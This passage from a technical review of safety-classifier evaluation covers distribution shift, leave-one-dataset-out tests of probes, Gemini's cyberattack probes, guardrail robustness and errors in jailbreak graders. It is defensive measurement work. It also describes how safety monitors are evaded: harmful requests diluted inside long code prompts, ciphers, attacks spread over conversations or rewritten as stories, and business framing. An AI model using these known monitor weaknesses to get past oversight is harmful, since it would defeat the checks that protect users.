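Miller's formulas use a normal approximation, which works badly for small safety tests. After 59 catches and no misses, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if recall were certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. In its simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

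A measured failure rate also depends on what testers count as one trial. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The report doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response. Similarly, an attacker who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100.

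The same clean record may also justify different claims depending on how many attempts people make in live use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must complete four steps to do something dangerous. Testers start it at each step ten times, and it always fails. They want to show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at single steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The second case may apply to a misuse classifier when a user can save each partial answer and continue from there.

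Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in live use than in the test. They point out that the test doesn't check this assumption.

### Correcting a score for a known kind of change

Every guarantee so far depends on an assumption like this. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), a paper on guarantees for language models that screen prompts, defines the miss rate for independent draws from one fixed distribution. If live inputs come from another distribution, the guarantee no longer applies. A developer can still correct the score in two special cases.

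The first is covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 harmful test requests were in English and 100 were in other languages, and the classifier caught 891 of the English ones (99%) and 59 of the others (59%). If only half of the live harmful requests are in English, the developer weights each test case by its language group's share of live use divided by that group's share of the test. The weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for English and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the rest. The weighted catches are 495 and 295 out of 1,000, so recall is 79%, and the classifier misses 21 harmful conversations a day instead of 5.

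Importance weighting gives each test case x the weight w(x) = P_live(x)/P_test(x), so that the weighted average of errors over the test cases has the same expected value as the plain average over live cases. When existing tests don't match the expected conditions of use, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends a version of this method in which engineers estimate how often each class of situation will occur and reweight the test results accordingly.

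Importance weighting makes the estimate less certain. The 100 non-English cases now count for half of the estimate, and by a common approximation the 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. The more live use differs from the test, the larger some weights become. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee for classifiers trained with such weights. That guarantee also depends on the distance between the two distributions and on the number of labelled examples.

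The test must also include every kind of input that occurs in live use. Suppose 10% of harmful requests in live use arrive in a cipher that the test lacked. Their weight would be their live share, 0.1, divided by their test share, zero, so the test score cannot be corrected for them. If recall is 79% on the other requests, the developer can say only that overall recall is between 71%, if the classifier catches none of the enciphered requests, and 81%, if it catches all of them.

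Even where the test covers everything, the developer rarely knows how to weight the results. It can measure each language's share of all traffic, but it needs each language's share of harmful requests, including the ones it missed. It could estimate this by dividing the number of catches in each language by the test recall for that language, but that assumes recall hasn't changed since the test.

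The second case is label shift, in which only the prevalence changes. If the developer knows the new prevalence, the precision formula is all it needs. If not, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate it without any live labels. The share of traffic that the classifier flags is m = πr + (1 − π)f. Rearranging gives

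π = (m − f) / (r − f).

In the screening example, m is 0.10095%, and the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. With more than two classes, the method inverts the whole confusion table. Lipton and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as the table is invertible. With two classes, the table is invertible whenever recall and the false positive rate differ. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also describes a maximum-likelihood alternative that uses the classifier's scores.

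But when harm is this rare, the estimate is extremely sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the developer believes the rate is 0.1% but it is really 0.101%, the formula gives about 205 harmful conversations a day instead of 100. If the rate is really 0.099%, it gives about minus five. To measure the rate with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, people would have to label 10 million harmless conversations. Even if the developer knew the rate exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance by about 100 from day to day, which is about as large as the total number of harmful conversations caught, so the developer would have to average over weeks.

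The correction also assumes that recall stays the same. If a new phrasing reduces the daily catches from 95 to 48 while 100 harmful conversations still arrive, the formula gives an estimate of about 50.

### What holds when the change is unknown

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that doesn't require the developer to know which kind of change has occurred. For a classifier from a given family, such as all linear classifiers on the same inputs,

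live error ≤ test error + ½d + λ.

Error here means the share of all cases that the classifier labels wrongly. The divergence, d, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers in the family can differ between test and live inputs. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of test inputs and 12% of live ones, the gap is 10 percentage points, and ½d is the largest such gap for any pair in the family. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test and live error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

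The proof compares the developer's classifier with this best joint classifier. On live inputs, the developer's classifier can be wrong only where the best one is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on live inputs than on test inputs, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

The divergence doesn't depend on labels, so developers can estimate it from unlabelled conversations. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related quantity by training a classifier to tell test inputs from live ones. If no classifier in the family can tell them apart well, the divergence is small. But their full bound adds a term for the uncertainty of the estimate. For a linear classifier with 1,000 input features and 10 million unlabelled examples each from testing and live use, that term alone is about 23 percentage points.

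λ is harder to deal with, because nobody can calculate it without live labels. If a policy change turns many harmless texts into harmful ones, no classifier can label them correctly under both policies, and λ is large even though the texts are identical. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes for this reason that a divergence of zero may not be enough.

When harm is rare, even a tight bound on the overall error rate wouldn't establish much. The 100 harmful conversations in the screening example make up 0.001% of traffic, so a classifier proven to be wrong on at most 0.2% of live conversations could still miss all 100.

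When inputs and labels can change in any way between the test and live use, no guarantee about live performance is possible. Suppose a classifier has 95% recall on the test, but all harmful users then switch to a cipher absent from the test, and the classifier flags none of their conversations. Its live recall is zero. Kaur argues more generally that a clean test gives no information about inputs it practically never includes, and that nearly all live use could consist of such inputs.

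Unlabelled live data can't settle the question either. The enciphered conversations could be puzzles that hobbyists send each other or requests for help with weapons. The texts, scores and flags would be the same in either case, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer. An alarm that compares unlabelled inputs could at most detect that the cipher is new. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) treats the general problem as unsolvable without restrictions on how the two sets of data may differ.

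Little is known about how closely current tests of misuse classifiers resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries were a sample of ordinary use, and a test of attacks should differ from ordinary use. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic and considered building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

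## Experiments that test safety classifiers on unfamiliar data

To find out how a classifier copes with unfamiliar inputs, researchers can train it on prompts from some sources and test it on a source left entirely out of training. This doesn't require real attack traffic, and the test prompts are labeled, so researchers can count the errors directly.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested safety classifiers on unfamiliar data using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to make a model reveal a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent will read, such as an e-mail. The harmless prompts range from general questions to e-mails from the energy company Enron. Fomin's main classifiers were linear probes,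 which calculate a score from a language model's internal values as it finishes processing the prompt.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The usual way to test such a classifier is cross-validation. Researchers pool all the datasets, split the pool into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Nearly every test prompt therefore comes from a dataset also used in training. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, researchers train on all the datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat this for every dataset. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 rounds.

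A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. This means it ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs in cross-validation and 8.8% on unseen datasets. The drop did not appear on a separate test set, where the AUC was 0.997, because those prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

Across four models, the gap between cross-validation scores and scores on unseen datasets ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The smallest model had the widest gap and the largest model had the narrowest, but a partial run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave an AUC of only 0.910 on unseen datasets. A bigger model alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

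Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the Llama probe's accuracy with and without training on the same source:

| Dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
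| Enron | Harmless company e-mail | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated contexts and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little, but the large ones matter in practice. The probe's false positive rate on the Enron e-mails, all of which are harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. If a company added this probe to an e-mail assistant, it could flag about one in six ordinary messages.

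Developers also can't easily predict which new sources a probe will handle poorly. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and only 43% of HarmBench when each was unseen. A probe on Llama caught 99% of the prompt injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model, caught none.

### Learning the source instead of the harm

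Fomin suspected that the probes were partly learning to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. If every training prompt laid out like a company e-mail is harmless, a probe can classify those prompts correctly from the layout alone, much as age alone could have separated the students from the patients in the blood-test example. This kind of clue, a dataset shortcut, works in cross-validation because the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, but it stops working on prompts from a new source.

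Datasets leave recognisable traces. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

The one-sided datasets don't account for the whole gap. Fomin also compared accuracy on only the mixed datasets, leaving out one that was 95% malicious, and the gap on the other five was still 12.5 points. About a tenth of the prompts were harmless ones that appeared in more than one dataset, which made the unseen datasets look easier than they were.

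To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a program that re-expresses a model's internal values as many separate features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The probe gives each feature j a weight w<sub>j</sub>. If w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> is the weight after retraining without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r<sub>j</sub> = the smallest value of w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub> over all datasets i.

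If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe but 0.3 once one dataset is removed, its retention is 0.15, so most of its apparent usefulness depended on that dataset. Fomin treated retention of 0.5 or less as a sign of a shortcut and found 14 shortcuts among the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama, and 22 among the top 50 on Google's Gemma. These counts depend on the chosen cut-off. On Llama, the share of shortcuts is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

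But when Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. So Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence by altering the prompts themselves. It trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time, and these were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two datasets. A language model then made the harmful prompts harmless without changing their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the rewritten prompts. When these prompts were rephrased with the same harmless meaning, the probes correctly passed 83–100% of them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop)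 a Python process.

Wang and colleagues also tried a classifier that only counts words and short sequences of words. On familiar data it was usually more than 95% accurate, almost as accurate as the probes. A classifier can therefore score highly on familiar data without any grasp of what makes a request harmful.

### Attempts to close the gap

More varied training data seems to help. One of Wang and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a single harmful dataset and detected 7.5% of HarmBench and 15% of AdvBench. Fomin's probe on the same model was trained on 16 datasets and detected 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, so it still missed more than half of HarmBench. The comparison is rough because the two probes differ in other ways.

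Machine learning has standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data. Fomin tried seven:

| Method | Change on unseen datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the probe against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the model's internal values that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
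| Reduce the influence of large datasets more gently | −0.5 |
| Give every category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Delete the shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these is close to the gaps of 8 points or more. Removing the directions that identify the dataset made results worse overall, whereas removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The probe's recall fell by 34 points on InjecAgent but rose by 21 on another set of prompt injections. Fomin takes this as a sign that information about where a prompt came from overlaps with information about whether it is malicious. That seems plausible, because an instruction to an AI agent in the middle of an e-mail may be both typical of one dataset and a real sign of an attack.

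David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success by changing what the language model reads. They add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify it, take the probe's reading there, and then discard the instruction so that the answer to the user doesn't change. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks, this raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, worked about as well for ranking prompts as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest and very small on one of the three models, and David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap.

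### Released guardrail models on new prompts

These probes were research tools, but several companies release guardrail models, which are language models that label prompts safe or unsafe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

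Accuracy on the two sets is hard to compare because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A model that labels nearly everything safe would be much less accurate on the new set even if its recall stayed the same. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B behaves much like this. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the published totals imply that it caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so its recall may not have fallen. Qwen3Guard's recall did fall, by the same calculation, from about 90% on the public prompts to 29–36% on the new ones.

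It is less clear why Qwen3Guard did so badly. Young suggests it may have seen the public prompts in training, but says he can't prove this. The new prompts may also be harder, since he wrote them for the study and chose attack styles he expected to work. Some of the labels are debatable too. One of his new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many companies would want their model to answer it. Part of the gap could therefore come from different definitions of harmful content.

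### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built its tests around differences it expected between training data and real use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. Probes are attractive because they use internal values that Gemini computes anyway, so running one can cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read every prompt. Anthropic has developed probe-based classifiers for similar reasons.

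As Gemini reads a prompt, it represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an activation. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for the token. It then averages the scores over the whole prompt. With n tokens, activations x<sub>j</sub> and weights w, the score is

(1/n) Σ w · x<sub>j</sub>.

An attention probe also learns how much each token should count, so it can give more weight to "exploit" than to "the".

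The team tested each probe on nine kinds of input but left some of them out of the training and validation data:

| Kind of test input | In training? | In validation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless short questions about cybersecurity | Yes | No |
| Harmless conversations about cybersecurity | Yes | No |
| Harmless long prompts | No | No |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes |
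| Attacks spread over a conversation | Yes | No |
| Long prompts containing an attack | No | No |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | No | No |

No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets. Even among ordinary short prompts, the validation set had none about coding, while the test set had only coding prompts. The developers therefore had to choose an operating threshold without seeing the kinds of input it would later be tested on.

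### What the weights 50, 5 and 2 imply

To choose the threshold, Kramár and colleagues combined the different errors into one number, which they also used to compare probes on the test data. They gave false positives on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. The published test results match the formula

weighted error = (50F + 5M + 2S) / 57,

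where F is the average false positive rate on ordinary short and long prompts, M is the average miss rate over the five kinds of attack, and S is the average false positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions and conversations.

With these weights, one extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten extra points of misses. Each miss still counts far more than each false alarm, because attacks are rare. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, one point of false positives is about 100,000 false alarms and ten points of misses is 10 harmful conversations, so one miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the ratio would be only about 100 to 1. A company that used the same weights for a product with more abuse would be treating each miss as much less serious, perhaps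 without noticing.

The weights also set no maximum error, so they can be used to rank probes but not to reject one. The total can hide a serious weakness on one kind of input. Kramár and colleagues at first gave misses a weight of 1. On that measure, an attention probe that missed 92% of attacks in long prompts had a weighted error of 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed 13% of them when used as a classifier. The team raised the weight to 5 because the miss rates were so high. With a separate limit for each kind of input, the attention probe would have failed from the start.

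### Prompts much longer than the training examples

The long prompts could run to about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues made them by surrounding a request with huge amounts of program code. With the final weights, the results were:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
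| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax (20-head version) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails when ordinary tokens far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that each token in a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request averages 4 on its own, but with 9,900 tokens of code around it the average is −0.95. An attention probe can tolerate more surrounding code. If it gives each token of the request 100 times as much weight as a token of code, the request still accounts for about half of the total weight at this length. In 900,000 tokens of code, however, its share is about 1%.

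The team's MultiMax probes use the highest token scores instead of an average, so extra code can't dilute the signal. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored too high, a prompt with 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. This would explain why one MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

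The rolling attention probe, which the team selected for further experiments, averages the scores within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence. It missed 3.0% of long attacks despite having trained only on short prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts had a lower weighted error, 2.38% compared with 2.64% for the rolling attention probe, but its training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory.

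The team fixed the problem with length, but other weaknesses remained. The selected probe missed 26% of the attacks spread over a conversation. The training data included only 41 attacks of this kind, compared with 1,928 short ones. The probe also missed 42% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, had the same weaknesses to a lesser degree, missing 14% and 21% of these two kinds. When the team passed the 8% of prompts that the probe was least sure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

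A developer who tested only on short prompts would have approved the ordinary attention probe. Choosing the threshold more carefully could not have revealed the probe's failure on long prompts, because the validation set contained none.

### Choosing the winner on the validation data

Developers also make a validation score less reliable when they use it to choose between classifiers, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose a team trains 100 classifiers that all have a true recall of 90%, and tests each on 500 harmful cases. If their errors are independent, the highest measured recall will be about 93.4%, but that classifier will score about 90% on new cases of the same kind.

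Kramár and colleagues used a separate test set for this reason. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced the weighted test error by 0.8 points on average compared with a typical version, and by much less for most designs. For one kind of linear probe, the chosen version had an error of 8.6%, slightly worse than the typical version's 8.4%. The best of the 100 had an error of 4.7%, but the team couldn't have identified it with the validation data it had.

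The danger is greater when the validation data differ from the data in use, because developers may then select a classifier for habits that are of no use later. A competition held in 2026 by PAN, which organises shared tasks in text analysis, gave an extreme example. In one task, entrants had to decide whether an AI system's written reasoning in response to a request was safe. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, describes four systems that did much worse in the competition's test than in validation:

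| System | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rules that look for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees using 28 features of the text | 0.502 | 0.362 |

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, 2PR/(P + R). The competition averaged this score over the safe and unsafe labels. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two labels were equally common.

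The training examples were in one language and were typically 8,000–12,000 characters long. The test examples averaged 424 characters and came in more than 15 languages. In a related task on recognising AI-written solutions, Condrey found that 94% of a group of training examples contained the phrase "Final Answer", and none of the test examples did. A classifier that relied on this phrase would have scored very well in validation.

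Condrey calls this the "validation illusion." The two best systems in validation were also the two best in the test, so he overstates the result when he says that validation and test scores moved in opposite directions. Validation gave some idea of which systems were better, but it predicted their test scores badly and ranked XLM-RoBERTa above the simple word counts, which did better in the test.

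Condrey did better by judging separately whether the request was harmful and whether the reply refused it. A version that combined these answers with other signals scored 0.66 and came third. The winning team scored 0.75, still below XLM-RoBERTa's validation score. These results come from one entrant's account of a competition whose training and test data differed unusually widely, so other classifiers' scores may drop less.

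Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how much the loss from such a choice depends on distribution shift. They studied safety routers, which send each request to one of several language models to try to get the safest answer. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model, and sometimes pick that model using the same data they then score it on. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because it would require knowing the test results in advance.

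Bhatti and Vaddina compared choosing a model in hindsight like this with choosing one on separate data, using results from up to 44 models on 393 harmful requests. When they split the requests at random, the model chosen in hindsight gave harmful answers 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points less often than the model chosen on separate data. When they held out whole categories of harm, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points. With all 44 models to choose from, the model chosen in hindsight gave no harmful answers on the held-out categories, while the one chosen on the other categories gave harmful answers to 11.3% of requests. The router did 8.2 points worse than the model chosen in hindsight, but 3.1 points better than the model chosen on the other categories, which is the one a developer could actually have picked.

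Bhatti and Vaddina also examined seven safety datasets chosen by fixed rules, and the effect passed their preregistered statistical test in only three. They studied language models rather than misuse classifiers, but a developer who compares ten classifiers on one validation set and publishes the winner's score on that set is making the same mistake. The developer should score the winner on new data, preferably from sources not used to choose it.

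### From a held-out gap to a product's traffic

Leave-one-dataset-out tests show convincingly that a classifier can do very well on familiar sources and much worse on new ones. Together with experiments like Wang and colleagues' tests on rewritten prompts, they also help explain the drop. However, subtracting Fomin's 8 points from a classifier's validation score would not give a valid forecast of its live performance.

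The gap depends on what the product's users send. On unseen datasets, the same Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the general questions in the Dolly dataset and 17.4% of the Enron e-mails. A general chatbot and an e-mail assistant could therefore have very different false-positive rates with this probe, and a single average wouldn't describe either.

The gap also depends on how researchers divide the data. When Fomin left AdvBench and HarmBench out of training one at a time, the probe was right on 71% of their prompts on average. This fell to 45% when both were left out together, because the probe could no longer learn about one from the other. Both figures are valid, but a developer can't know which is closer to its own situation without knowing how much its future traffic will resemble its training data.

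Fomin warns that the method understates the gap in live use if the datasets were all made in similar ways, and may overstate or understate it if they don't resemble the product's traffic. Kramár and colleagues' approach is more informative for a particular product, because they chose held-out inputs to match changes they expected in Gemini. But their long prompts were artificial, and their results don't measure how often real users would send similar ones. A developer needs labelled cases from a product's own traffic to estimate the gap for that product.

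Leave-one-dataset-out tests also use fixed attacks, so they can't measure how well a classifier copes with people who adapt to it.

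## Errors in the graders that score the tests

The experiments above compared a classifier's decisions with labels on the prompts. When testers attack a whole system, someone must also read each reply and judge whether it is harmful. Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early studies counted an attack as successful if the reply didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase, so a cooperative but useless answer counted as a success.

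Most researchers now use a grader, usually a second language model, to judge whether replies are harmful. The attack success rate they report is the share of attempts that the grader marks as harmful. But the grader is also a classifier, with its own recall and false positive rate, and both can change when it scores replies unlike those used to check it. Studies that replay real conversations also rely on such graders.

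### Human labels on replies from attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks how well graders judge the replies that models give under attack. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, both directly and with four kinds of attack. They and hired annotators labelled 6,642 of the replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these replies, and the annotators labelled the rest. The researchers also reviewed 90 of the annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

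The study covers three ways replies can differ from those a grader was built for. Attacks can distort the text of a reply (attack shift), models have different writing styles (model shift), and some subjects are harder to judge than others (data shift). For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

The researchers compared four widely used graders on 2,746 replies, chosen so that half were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was only slightly better, at 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). Results depended on the combination of attack and model. On direct requests, HarmBench's grader correctly scored 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's replies, the AUC of a grader called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across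 the attacks, where 0.5 is chance.

These results cover only difficult replies. To avoid paying people to read thousands of plain refusals, the researchers had them label only replies that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged. People judged 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. (The paper's text swaps the two percentages, but it also says that labels become rarer as harmfulness rises, which fits the counts.) If 900 of 1,000 replies were refusals that any grader would recognise, a grader that guessed on the other 100 would still be 95% accurate. The study also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

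Still, the difficult replies can decide the result of an attack test. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and testers usually count a success if the grader flags any reply. If a grader wrongly flags each harmless reply with a 1% probability, independently, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. In one of the paper's comparisons, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. That correction can only lower a rate, because it doesn't add back harmful replies that the grader missed.

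The researchers recommend it anyway, along with collecting several flagged replies to a request before declaring the model broken. They also released two datasets. JudgeStressTest has 971 replies that most graders got wrong, for testing new graders. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests whose replies graders judged most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. The researchers chose these requests because graders did well on them, so accuracy may be lower on new replies. Attackers also won't limit themselves to subjects that are easy to grade.

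### Studies that find good agreement with people

Graders do much better in other studies. Mu tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same language model for the five that needed one. The best was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It was 92.3% accurate on 400 replies that included refusals, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. On 330 replies without refusals, it was 95.2% accurate with a false positive rate of 3.9%, so its good results weren't just due to refusals being easy to grade.

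HarmBench's grader was 88.3% accurate on Mu's first set, far better than in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Part of the difference is probably because Mu's sets weren't limited to replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. The replies in the first set also came from older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Mu warns that the teams behind JADES and another grader created the two datasets, and may have built similar ideas of success into their datasets and graders.

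Only 73 of the 330 replies in Mu's second set were successful attacks, so a grader that never flagged anything would be 78% accurate. The grader from JailbreakBench, another public test suite, was 85.5% accurate, but about 35% of the replies it flagged were not successful attacks.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the grader agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 replies, deliberately chosen to include many on which graders disagreed. Their final label for 108 of these was "ambiguous or partial". GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear replies, or 78%.

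A high rate of agreement between a grader and people can hide errors that mostly go in one direction. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take spoken input, audited 500 replies and found that the grader agreed with people on 90.8% of them. The grader wrongly flagged 43 safe replies as unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones. As a result, it rated 45% of the replies unsafe, compared with 37% according to people.

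### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

If testers know how often the grader errs, they can correct the measured rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is the earlier formula for estimating prevalence from a classifier's flag rate, applied to the grader. If p is the share of replies that the grader flags, r its recall and s its specificity (one minus its false positive rate), the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true share of harmful replies is

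θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

Suppose a grader flags 80% of harmful replies (its recall) and passes 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). If it reports an attack success rate of 10%, the true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 6.7%. The error is proportionally larger when the true rate is 1%. Out of 10,000 replies, the grader correctly flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 495 harmless ones, so it reports 5.75%. A model that never gives a harmful reply would still score about 5%.

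A developer therefore can't verify a target of "below 1%" by checking whether this grader reports less than 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the target instead, so that the developer tests whether the observed rate is below 5.75%. But this threshold is correct only if the estimates of the grader's error rates are accurate. An observed rate of 5.75% means a true rate of 1% if specificity is 95%, 2.3% if it is 96%, and zero if it is 94.25%. Unless the developer knows specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point, they can't tell whether the model met the target.

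To allow for this uncertainty, Feng and colleagues lower the pass mark according to how many labelled replies the developer used to measure the grader's errors. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 harmless and 200 harmful replies, and the grader then scores 10,000 others. At 95% confidence, the pass mark drops to about 4.6%. A model that never gave a harmful reply would fail more often than not, because its expected score is 5%. By the earlier calculation, if people read 299 of that model's replies and found none harmful, they could claim a harmful-reply rate below 1%.

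In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare these two uses of human labels more generally. An accurate grader helps most when the true rate is near 50%, while direct human labelling does better when the rate is close to zero, as safety targets usually require. The same difficulty arises in medicine with rare conditions. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct an observed HIV prevalence of 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The test's specificity had been measured on only 32 people without HIV.

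### When the grader's errors change

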